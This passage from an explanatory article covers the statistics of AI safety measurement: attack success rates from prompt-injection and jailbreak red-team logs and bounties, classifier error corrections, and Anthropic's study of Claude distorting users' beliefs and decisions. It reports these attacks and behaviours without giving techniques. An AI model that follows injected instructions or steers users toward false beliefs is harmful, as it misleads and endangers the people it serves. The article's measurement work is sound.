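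They also show that the spread of success rates across goals determines how quickly repeated tries reach the remaining goals. If the density of goals with a success rate near p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, the share of goals still unreached after k tries shrinks like k^(−b) for large k. With b = 0.3, for example, it takes ten times as many tries to halve that share. Attacks on one small model, Llama 3 8B, succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of tries, so it had no such group of prompts with success rates near zero, and its average attack success rate rose much faster.

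Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual goals instead of extending the average curve. In simulations, this cut the error in b by a factor of about ten. The method still relies on guesses about the goals that matter most in a long attack. A goal with no successes in 100 tries could have a true rate of zero or nearly 1%, and the log has too little data to distinguish the two. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the average does not follow a clean power law, which makes it unsafe to extrapolate from 100 tries to 1,000.

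The equal-vulnerability formula can be badly off over many attempts. In a benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If all goals had been equally vulnerable, the 4.7% rate would have implied 38% within ten tries, fairly close to the measured rate, but 99% within 100.

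The July card for Opus 5 contains an even closer match to the invented example. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and in a similar test of computer use, 0.54% did. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one of 14. If all the scenarios in each test had been equally vulnerable, about 27 coding scenarios and 9 computer-use scenarios would have had successes. A reader who saw only the two averages would conclude that the model was equally robust in both settings. A developer could fix one bad scenario fairly easily, but successes in 13 suggest a more general weakness.

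The computer-use test had 2,800 tries, but successes cluster by scenario, so its precision depends mostly on the number of scenarios, which was 14. The Wilson interval for one scenario in 14 runs from 1% to 31%, and for 13 in 40 it runs from 20% to 48%. Even these intervals assume the scenarios are a random sample of possible ones, although somebody designed or selected them.

### Errors in the log itself

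Some red-team logs leave out failed attempts. A bounty programme pays testers for successful attacks, so they have little reason to report anything else. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a bounty in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of a set of biological safety questions. A success rate can't be calculated from the submissions to such a programme unless the organiser also logs failed attempts. Twenty accepted submissions could come from 200 attempts, a rate of 10%, or from 200,000, a rate of 0.01%. Gray Swan logged failed attempts in a public contest on prompt injection and published the number of successful and total attempts for each model. The contest had more than 272,000 attempts in all.

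The success rate in a log can also be misleading if testers stop working on each goal after their first success, because the log will then contain far more tries at the hardest goals. Suppose testers succeed on half of their tries at one goal and 1% of their tries at another. They will need two tries on average for the first and 100 for the second, so the log will show about two successes per 102 tries, or 2%. With the same number of tries at both goals, the rate would have been 25.5%.

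Averaging the testers' individual rates has the opposite effect. If a tester succeeds on try N and the analyst records a rate of 1/N, a goal with a true rate of 1% will show an average of about 4.7%, because the few testers who succeed early get very high rates. Making a fixed number of tries per goal, and continuing after a success, avoids both errors. If that is impractical, the analyst should at least record which try first succeeded for each goal.

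A single persistent tester can dominate a log. If 50 people make 10,000 attempts with 100 successes, and one of them accounts for 4,000 attempts and 90 successes, the overall success rate is 1%, but the rate for the other 49 people is 0.17%. Both rates are correct, but they describe different groups of testers. A simple interval around the 1% ignores how much the rate depends on whether that one person took part.

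A pooled success rate can mislead when the developer fixes weaknesses during the exercise. If 100 of the first 5,000 attempts succeed, the developer patches the weakness, and then only 10 of the next 5,000 succeed, the pooled rate is 1.1%, which matches neither the 2% rate before the patch nor the 0.2% rate after it. Part of the drop could also come from testers having used up their best ideas. The developer can separate this from the patch's effect by replaying the old attacks on the new version and giving testers time to find new ones.

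Finally, a developer may withhold whole categories, such as attacks involving biological weapons, for security reasons. If it publishes a rate of 1% for categories that make up 80% of the attempts, the rate for the full log could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. Readers can work out that range only if they know the size of the withheld part, and publishing that size doesn't reveal how the attacks work.

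### What recent system cards disclose

Developers now disclose much more about these tests than a single percentage. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes a one-week bounty with 11 scenarios, in which testers did not know which model they were attacking. Success rates ranged from 0.19% to 14.29% of valid attempts. Each tester could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. This prevents testers from inflating the rate by repeating a trick, but it also removes their incentive to continue after a success, which affects hard and easy goals as described above. Claude models ran without the protections used in Anthropic's products, while other companies' models ran with whatever safeguards they were sold with.

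The denominator may depend on the model's behaviour. In a post on browser agents, Anthropic calculated success as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered. If an agent never opens the page with the hidden instructions, that attack isn't counted, so two models may face different sets of attacks. For the browser test in the July card, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the attack.

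That test also produced several different figures for one model. When Opus 4.8 ran with reasoning on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios (63%). With safeguards on, 0.08% of attempts succeeded, in one scenario. VentureBeat praised the earlier Opus 4.8 card for separating results by surface (coding, browser and so on). It said other developers did not do this, and noted that the numbers differ by an order of magnitude between surfaces.

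In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results on fixed prompts with 95% intervals, but it also tested the model against attackers who adapt over several turns and reported those results by attacker budget. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n, so the results directly measure how well it withstands repeated attempts. In a separate internal test of prompt injection, the defence succeeded on 99.79% of queries. From that average alone, the share of attackers' goals achieved within 100 independent tries could be anywhere from 0.21% to 19%.

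Developers still report uncertainty intervals for only some red-team figures. Anthropic's July tables for coding, computer use and browsers mark the best score in each column but give no margins of error, and a note states that the marking ignores them. Anthropic does say in the text that in one test, a rise from 0.39% to 0.43% came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts and is indistinguishable from noise.

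When a developer publishes counts but no confidence interval, readers can compute the interval. In September Anthropic reported that on one benchmark, attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs when the older model answered in place of Fable 5.1, and four times in 5,471 when Fable 5.1 answered directly. It concluded that the substitution did not weaken the defence. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 0.01% to 0.34% and 0.03% to 0.19%, so the data show no difference, but they are also consistent with the older model being several times as vulnerable.

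Benchmarks can also change between system cards. One benchmark uses attacks that Gray Swan collected in its contests. In July, Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks and reported success rates within 15 tries of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the benchmark had about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic then reported 4.8% for Opus 5, and OpenAI reported 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's July figure of 2.0% therefore come from different tests. The September figures are more comparable, though the safeguards around the models may still have differed.

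Anthropic also stopped reporting results for models that contestants had attacked directly. Attacks tailored to a model tend to work best against that model, so its rate would be too high relative to the others.

### What a log can support

If the judge was right, one recorded success proves that the version tested had a weakness, even without a denominator or a random sample. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their criticism when its purpose is to find examples and unexpected failures.

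Failures are weaker evidence. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote that 6,000 failed attempts in a public challenge gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The rule of three puts the success rate below 0.05% per attempt, but only for attempts like those in the challenge.

Red-team logs can also be used to calculate an attack success rate under a fixed protocol. In July, 0.56% of coding attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Comparing these rates is reasonable because both models faced the same attacker, scenarios and number of tries. The rates are good evidence that the newer model resists that attacker better, but the September results show that they imply little about its resistance to a stronger attacker.

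Red-team logs cannot show how often successful attacks happen outside testing. Suppose the tested attacks succeed on 1% of tries. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such an attack, about one in a million contains a successful one. If only one in 10 million contains an attack, about one in a billion contains a successful one. The frequency of attacks has to be estimated from user traffic, and real attackers may succeed more or less often than testers. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they are targeting and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, both of which would lower their success rate. But they may also know methods that no tester tried.

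## Correcting for classifier errors

Developers nearly always rely on a classifier to estimate how often something happens in ordinary traffic. In the invented log, the classifier's mistakes raised the figure from 0.10% to 0.15%. Developers can correct much of this error by having people check some of the labels. The corrected figure usually has a much wider interval than the raw one, because people can check only a small number of labels.

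### From the flagged share to the true rate

Let θ be the true share of cases. The classifier flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. It also flags a fraction of the non-cases equal to 1 − specificity. The expected flagged share p is the sum of the two:

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

For the invented log this gives 0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.0007, or 0.15%. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

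θ̂ = (p̂ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms from the observed flagged share p̂, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for missed cases. The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the classifier flags cases at a higher rate than non-cases.

When events are rare, the answer depends heavily on specificity. If the classifier flags 0.15% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives these true rates:

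| Specificity | Implied true rate |
|---:|---:|
| 99.99% | 0.175% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% |
| 99.93% | 0.10% |
| 99.90% | 0.06% |
| 99.85% | 0% |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 99.95% to 99.90% halves the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 99.93%, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% only lowers the estimate from 0.114% to 0.089%. If specificity is set below 99.85%, the formula gives a negative rate, which usually means the assumed specificity is too low for this log.

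*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a paper on content moderation, reaches the same conclusion. Its authors therefore tune their labelling prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level. They add that most of their false alarms are borderline material, so a figure inflated by them may still track unpleasant material, but it no longer measures policy violations.

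The correction can be large even for common events. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a similar adjustment to labels on 2,977 British police incident logs. Human reviewers had found that the model flagged signs of vulnerability too often, and the adjustment reduced the share of incidents in an "uncertain" category from 17.3% to 5.7%.

### Adding the uncertainty of the human labels

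Developers never know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity exactly. They estimate both from records that people have labelled, and those estimates have sampling error too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this error. Write Se and Sp for the estimated sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of conversations in the log, m₁ for the number of human-labelled cases and m₀ for the number of human-labelled non-cases. The interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 √V, where

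V = [ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ̂² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The terms in the numerator account for uncertainty from sampling the log, estimating specificity and estimating sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one failure to each group of human labels, and make a similar small adjustment to the log. Without the added labels, the error rate of a classifier with no observed errors would appear to be known exactly.

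Suppose the classifier flags 400 of 500 human-labelled true cases and seven of 10,000 human-labelled non-cases. The interval for the invented log runs from about 0.02% to 0.16%. If the error rates were known exactly, it would run from 0.09% to 0.11%. About 97% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on seven false alarms. Reducing that variance to the level of the log's sampling variance would require about 470,000 labelled non-cases.

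Analysts can also get an interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and recomputing the estimate. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, resamples the test results and the human-labelled records, so its intervals reflect error from both.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The interval covered the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, a public dataset in which people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, their interval covered the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, with average widths of 18 to 27 percentage points. Both results are encouraging, but neither test focused on events as rare as one in a thousand.

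They also work out how to divide a labelling budget between cases and non-cases. For the invented log, minimising V directly gives about 66 labelled non-cases per labelled case. Their shortcut, which assumes a nearly perfect classifier, gives about 40. They suggest starting with a pilot of perhaps ten of each, but ten non-cases are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate of 7 in 10,000.

A developer could also skip the classifier, have people label a random sample of conversations, and count the cases. For the invented log, this would be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same number of randomly chosen labels, by Lee and colleagues' criterion. The correction would be more precise only if the classifier's false alarm rate were below about 0.05%, roughly half the true rate. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the criterion, though one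 did on an easier benchmark.

A random sample would need about 500,000 conversations to yield 500 true cases, so developers usually build their labelled sets from records they already suspect. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when cases are far more common in the labelled set than in the log. But it assumes that the classifier has the same false-positive and false-negative rates on both, and this assumption often fails because the non-cases in such sets are unusually hard to classify.

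*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. On the 465 conversations that a human annotator considered harmless, false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90%. However, the set included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe, and those six were among the 20 tested. These models would probably raise far fewer false alarms on conversations about recipes and homework. Even the lowest rate, 3%, would make the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the invented log negative.

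### Auditing flagged and unflagged records separately

The developer can avoid this problem by having people label conversations from the log itself. They read a random sample of flagged conversations and another of unflagged ones, and the developer weights the result from each sample by the total number of flagged or unflagged conversations in the log. This method doesn't require a separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity.

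Suppose that the developer of the invented log audits 300 of its 1,500 flagged conversations and finds 180 true cases, or 60%. The Wilson interval for that share runs from 54% to 65%. Multiplied by the 0.15% of conversations that were flagged, this gives between 0.082% and 0.098% of the whole log. (The true precision is 53%, so the developer drew an unusually favourable sample and this interval just misses the truth, as 95% intervals occasionally do.)

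The developer also audits 3,000 of the 998,500 unflagged conversations and finds no cases. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged conversations could be cases. Adding the limits for the two groups gives a range of about 0.08% to 0.20% for the true rate. Possible misses account for about six-sevenths of the range's width. Adding limits this way guarantees only about 90% coverage, although actual coverage is usually higher.

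The classifier actually missed 200 cases, or about one in 5,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 55% of the time, so finding none in a sample of this size is weak evidence that the classifier misses few cases. Reading the other 1,200 flagged conversations would hardly help, because the range would still run from 0.08% to 0.18%.

A larger sample of unflagged conversations helps much more. A sample of 30,000 would contain about six of the missed cases and narrow the range to about 0.09% to 0.14%. At two minutes per conversation, labeling the extra 27,000 would take 900 hours.

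If a classifier gives each record a score, the developer can find missed cases with fewer labels by sampling more heavily just below the threshold for a flag, where missed cases often fall. Suppose 8,500 conversations fall just below the threshold and contain 180 of the 200 missed cases. If the developer takes half of its 3,000 labels for unflagged conversations from this group, it should find about 32 missed cases there. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains why such a sample remains valid even if the scores are poorly calibrated. The scores only divide the records into groups, and the estimate depends on random sampling within each group and correct weights.

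| Labels on unflagged conversations | Cases found | Approximate range for the true rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3,000 at random | 0 | 0.08% to 0.20% |
| 1,500 near the threshold, 1,500 elsewhere | 32 | 0.09% to 0.32% |
| 30,000 at random | 6 | 0.09% to 0.14% |
| 1,500 near the threshold, 28,500 elsewhere | 32 | 0.09% to 0.13% |

Sampling by score makes the estimate of missed cases about as precise, on average, as 14,000 random labels would. But it raises the upper limit, because only 1,500 labels now cover the 990,000 low-scoring conversations. Those conversations could include a kind of case the classifier doesn't recognise at all, such as one in a language it handles badly. Sampling by score is the better choice for a developer that wants the best single estimate, but getting a low upper limit also requires reading many low-scoring conversations.

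Auditing only flagged records is common, but it cannot produce a true rate. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors for behaviours such as claiming to have emotions on the same 10,066 chatbot replies from WildChat. The detectors flagged 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.2% and 3.8% of the replies, which gives some idea of how much uncorrected figures can differ. The 1.5% came from a two-stage detector that is supposed to flag a reply only if a language-model judge agrees, which is odd because the judge alone flagged only 0.4%. Akpinar and colleagues note that they annotated only flagged replies in their external datasets, so they could not estimate sensitivity or the true rate.

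### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a random sample of m records with both a human label Y and a classifier label Ŷ, each equal to 1 for a case and 0 otherwise. The analyst measures how much the classifier overcounts in the sample and subtracts that from the flagged share of the whole log:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

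A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the invented log would contain about seven false alarms and two missed cases. The classifier therefore overcounts by five in 10,000, or 0.05 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 0.10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size and gives its variance. Here the 95% margin would be about ±0.059 points. Estimating the rate from the sample's human labels alone would give ±0.062 points, so the million classifier labels narrow the margin very little.

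A later version, PPI++, gives the classifier only as much weight as it deserves:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ (p̂ − p̂ₛ)

Here Ȳ is the share of the sample that humans labelled as cases, and p̂ₛ is the share that the classifier flagged. If the sample has a smaller share of flagged conversations than the full log, it probably has too few cases as well, so the formula adjusts the estimate upward. For the invented log, the best weight λ is about 0.53, and the margin falls to about ±0.047 points. The two-part audit would have about the same average precision with 3,300 labels. It uses 300 of them on flagged conversations, while a random sample of 10,000 contains about 15 of these.

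*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier answers do not influence which records people label next. A team that finds a cluster of cases and then searches for more like them violates this assumption.

The labelled sample must also resemble the log. In a sample of 500 cases and 500 non-cases, the classifier misses about 100 cases and raises almost no false alarms. It therefore undercounts by 10 percentage points, and the formula would put the true rate in the log at about 10%. Lee and colleagues tested several methods on labelled sets in which the share of positives differed from that in the test data, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. Their simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, as Rogan–Gladen requires.

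### Using one set of labels to compare two models

A developer makes the same assumption when they estimate a classifier's error rates on one model's replies and use them to correct the figures for another model. This halves the cost of human labelling, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed that it can reverse the result.

In one experiment, two small models (Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5) answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and two larger models judged the replies. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw judgements showed it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and both 95% intervals for the difference lay well below zero.

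When the two models share the same estimated error rates, the corrected difference between them simplifies to

θ̂_A − θ̂_B = (p̂_A − p̂_B) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The false alarm rate cancels out, so the formula counts every difference in flagged share as a difference between the models, even if the judge just makes more mistakes on one of them. It then enlarges that difference by dividing it by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. One had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

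Separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for the first judge then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, shared error rates again produced a clear but false lead for Qwen 2.5. Fiedler's check for differences in J had been inconclusive there.

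A safety comparison could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an old model breaks a rule in 0.10% of conversations and a new one in 0.12%. The classifier catches 80% of violations by either model, but its false alarm rate is 0.07% for the old model and 0.03% for the new one, perhaps because the new model words its refusals differently. The classifier therefore flags 0.15% of the old model's conversations and 0.126% of the new model's. If the developer used the old model's error rates to correct both figures, it would estimate the new model's violation rate at 0.07% and report a 30% improvement when violations had risen by 20%.

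Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but these figures may not reveal the problem when events are rare. If specificity in the invented log fell from 99.93% to 99.85%, J would hardly change (0.799 to 0.798), but the corrected rate would fall from 0.10% to zero. An analyst should therefore calculate a separate interval for the false alarm rate and compare it with the flagged share.

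### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

These problems affect *Who's in Charge?*, a large and unusually open study that Anthropic published in January 2026. The researchers wanted to know how often Claude might lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions for them. They called this disempowerment potential, and called it actualized if the conversation showed signs that it had happened, for example if a user adopted and acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

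Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that looked irrelevant from the sample of 1,499,397. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential harm, then checked those rated moderate or severe for signs that the harm had occurred.

Severe potential for reality distortion, which involves false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. Actualized action distortion, in which users let Claude make personal choices and later showed regret, appeared in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). These are Wilson intervals, which account for sampling error but not for classifier errors.

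The interval for actualized reality distortion extends about 0.0035 percentage points on either side of the estimate. One false positive per 10,000 conversations would add 0.01 points, nearly three times as much. Removing those false positives would lower the rate to about 0.038%, well below the published interval. The same error rate would account for more than half of the action distortion figure.

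An error rate of one in 10,000 amounts to about 150 conversations. The study reports about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If Opus checked only those for actualized distortion, misclassifying just 2% of the negative ones would produce about 150 false positives.

#### How the researchers checked the labels

Opus gave exactly the same severity rating as one human labeller in 74% of 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. The comparisons covered seven ratings for each of 50 English conversations. The 96% figure is of little use for judging the published rates, because it counts a moderate conversation rated severe as agreement. The labelled conversations came from user feedback and included additional severe cases, so they don't represent ordinary traffic. Even 50 representative conversations with no false positives would only show that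 the false positive rate is below about 6%.

The check on actualized harm was more limited. The researchers revised the prompts until the output matched their own judgement on a handful of positive examples. They found no examples of actualized moral judgements to test. They argue that even a few confirmed positives are reasonable evidence that the false positive rate is low, since an error-prone classifier would have produced many false detections in such a large dataset.

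This argument gives some reason to think the classifier isn't very bad. But the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same examples, and a handful is too few to measure precision. Even if five out of five detections are correct, the true precision could be as low as 55%. One of the study's related measures also shows direct evidence of false positives. It was meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but the second most common pattern in the conversations it analyzed was the opposite, with users making Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant.

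Other errors would make the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, the initial screener discarded 11.7% of those in which the full classifier found moderate or severe potential. If it discarded the same share of actualized cases in the main sample, the 0.048% rate would rise to about 0.054%, which is also outside the published interval. That share may differ in ordinary traffic, where the screener discarded about 93% of conversations, compared with 78% in the test. The test also couldn't detect cases that both the screener and the full classifier missed.

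The researchers disclose most of what a reader needs to make these calculations. They publish their prompts, the exact agreement rates and the screener's losses, and they describe the limited validation of actualized cases. They say their results "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates". They also consider their rates for actualized harm a likely lower bound. That is plausible for the real number of people affected, but the count alone doesn't establish it, because false positives inflate it.

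Having people read 300 of the roughly 720 flagged conversations would measure precision to within about six percentage points and settle much of the doubt about false positives. It would also expose some very private conversations to strangers. Akpinar and colleagues raise this objection to routine manual review and suggest testing classifiers on synthetic and public conversations instead, though they accept that the results may not carry over to real traffic. A developer could ask users for permission, but the conversations of users who refuse may differ from those of users who agree. A developer that decides against any human review can still publish the corrected rate for several plausible error rates, so that readers see how much the figure depends on them.

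#### The trend in user feedback

In the rated conversations the study used to look for trends, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Actualized cases rose during the summer and fell again at the end of the period. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

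Subjects with high rates, such as relationships, made up a growing share of the rated conversations. This shift doesn't explain the whole trend, because the rates also rose within those subjects. A drop in complaints about simple errors could have pushed the figure up. A rise in ratings from satisfied users could have done the same, because conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

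Classifier error could also explain the trend. A constant false positive rate would raise every month's figure without creating a trend. But the conversations came from a succession of Claude models, and the classifier may have made more mistakes on the style of the later ones. This is the problem Fiedler describes, except that the comparison is between periods rather than between two models. Human labels from the start and end of the period would help test whether the classifier's error rate changed.

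### When the human labellers disagree

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that labellers agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. They suggest that if labellers differ systematically, the target may have to become a distribution of human judgements. Disagreement is normal when people label sensitive conversations, and it occurred among the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI.

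Suppose a second person reads the 300 flagged conversations in the audit. They accept 150 of the first reader's 180 cases and add 15 that the first reader had rejected, so the two agree on 85% of the conversations. Confirmed cases make up 0.075% of the log if both readers must accept a case, and 0.098% if one is enough. That difference is larger than the sampling error in this part of the audit, and auditing more conversations would not remove it.

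Disagreement matters even more for unflagged conversations, because each one labeled represents many that were not. If a reader wrongly marks one of the 3,000 as a case, the estimate rises by 0.033 percentage points, a third of the true rate. A second reader should therefore check every conversation marked as a case, and some of those marked as non-cases, since checking only the cases can correct false alarms but not misses.

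Labellers should also work without seeing the classifier's output, and the developer should keep their original labels even if a later discussion changes them. In AICompanionBench, the annotator's first labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the combined predictions of the 20 models. The annotator then revised the labels while able to see the models' predictions, and Ren and colleagues used the revised labels to score the same models. The revision may have corrected real mistakes, but it probably also made the models look more accurate than they are.

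A classifier can give consistent answers and still be wrong. When Akpinar and colleagues asked a language model to label each item three times, all three answers agreed for 86.8% of the labels. Repeated runs can reveal random errors, but not errors the model makes every time because it misapplies the definition.

Developers can reduce disagreement by making the definition more specific, though this may change what the figure measures. "Explicit statement of a plan" is easier to label than "signs of suicidal intent", but it leaves out people who only hint at one. Where reasonable people still disagree, the rate depends on whose judgement counts, so the developer has to include the voting rule in the target quantity, as in "conversations that at least two of three clinicians would label as a case".

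## Random noise added for privacy

An accurate count can reveal something about the people in the data. Suppose a developer reports 1,500 flagged conversations for a week, then revises the figure to 1,497 after one user deletes an account. Anyone who knows which user left can work out that they had three flagged conversations. Attackers can also combine many published totals to reconstruct individual records. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (Gong, 2022) reports that the US Census Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables and correctly reconstructed records for as many as 52 million people, 17% of the population.

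A publisher can prevent this by adding random noise to its figures. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. It compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. A publishing method M satisfies the standard if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The noise can be calibrated so that no result is more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it, or vice versa, where ε is the privacy-loss parameter. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 1.

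Slavković and Seeman (2022), in *Statistical Data Privacy*, explain that the same factor limits how far the published figures can change an attacker's odds. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a colleague had a flagged conversation could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% after seeing figures with ε = 1. At ε = 10, the limit would be 99.6%. Kao and Reiter say that researchers recommend values of about 1 or less, but that publishers often use larger ones to get more accurate figures. The Census Bureau raised ε from 6 in an early test release to 19.71 for its 2020 redistricting data, under a slightly looser version of the standard.

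### How the Laplace mechanism works

The most common way to meet the standard is the Laplace mechanism. In the invented log, the developer publishes the exact worldwide total but wants to protect the number of flagged conversations in each country. The developer applies the mechanism in four steps.

1. **Limit each person's contribution.** The developer counts at most five conversations per user, so one person can change the country counts by at most five in total. Call this limit Δ. (Privacy researchers call it "sensitivity", but it has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a classifier.)
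2. **Set the size of the noise.** The noise scale is b = Δ/ε. With ε = 1, b is 5.
3. **Add the noise.** For each country, the developer draws a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which has density (1/2b)·e^(−|z|/b), and adds it to the count.
4. **Publish the distribution.** The developer releases the noisy counts and states that the noise is Laplace with scale 5.

This meets the standard because the Laplace density falls off exponentially. Removing one person shifts the true counts by at most Δ, which changes the probability density of any published result by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), or e^ε.

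The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/b), so about 95% of draws lie within 3b of zero, which is ±15 here. Halving ε or doubling the number of conversations allowed per user doubles this margin. Lowering the per-user limit reduces the noise but leaves out more conversations, which biases the counts downward.

Privacy losses add up across releases. If the developer publishes such a table every week for a year with ε = 1, the total for someone who uses the product every week is 52. Dividing a yearly total of 1 equally among the weekly tables would require noise of scale 260, or about ±780 on every count. Other kinds of noise and more careful accounting can reduce the amount needed, but giving ε without the period it covers leaves out much of the guarantee.

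The developer in this example collects the true data and adds noise only to the results. A stricter approach randomises each record before the developer receives it. In randomised response with ε = 1, each person's record contains the true yes-or-no answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. The analyst can correct for this on average, but rare safety events are still hard to measure. For a true share of 0.15% among a million people, the margin would be about ±0.19 percentage points, which is larger than the share itself.

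### The count in the log and the rate behind it

*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (Du, Foot and colleagues, 2020) points out that people use "confidence interval" to mean two things when a figure contains privacy noise. One is a range for the confidential value in the sample, which allows only for the noise. The other is a range for the wider population, which must also allow for sampling error.

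Suppose the developer publishes a noisy count of 12 for one country. The noise alone gives a range of −3 to 27 for the actual number of flagged conversations, so the count is not very informative. A country with no flagged conversations has a 4.5% chance of a published count of 12 or more. Among 50 such countries, about two would have counts that high.

If the reader wants to know the underlying rate, not just the count in that week's log, the margin grows to about ±16. Sampling error adds little here because its variance, which for a rare count is roughly the count itself, is much smaller than the noise variance of 2b², or 50. Noise adds more uncertainty than sampling for counts below about 50. For a country with 300 flagged conversations, the sampling margin is ±34, and the noise increases it only to ±37.

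For a proportion, Kao and Reiter give the variance of the noisy share as

p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²)

The first term is the usual sampling variance and the second comes from the noise. The formula assumes that each person contributes one record. If one person can contribute up to m records, the second term is m² times as large. The table shows the approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for a true share of 2% and ε = 0.1.

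| Records | Sampling only | Sampling and noise |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | ±0.87 | ±2.90 |
| 10,000 | ±0.27 | ±0.39 |
| 100,000 | ±0.087 | ±0.091 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.0274 | ±0.0276 |

The noise more than triples the margin of error with a thousand records but hardly changes it with a million. This is because the noise margin is inversely proportional to the number of records, while the sampling margin is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Strong privacy therefore adds little uncertainty to a worldwide share but much more to breakdowns by country, age or language, where each group has fewer records.

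### Choosing an interval for a noisy share

Kao and Reiter tested several ways to turn a noisy share into an interval for the true rate. The simplest use the Wald and Wilson formulas with the noisy share and the larger variance. Both treat the combined error as normally distributed, although Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does.

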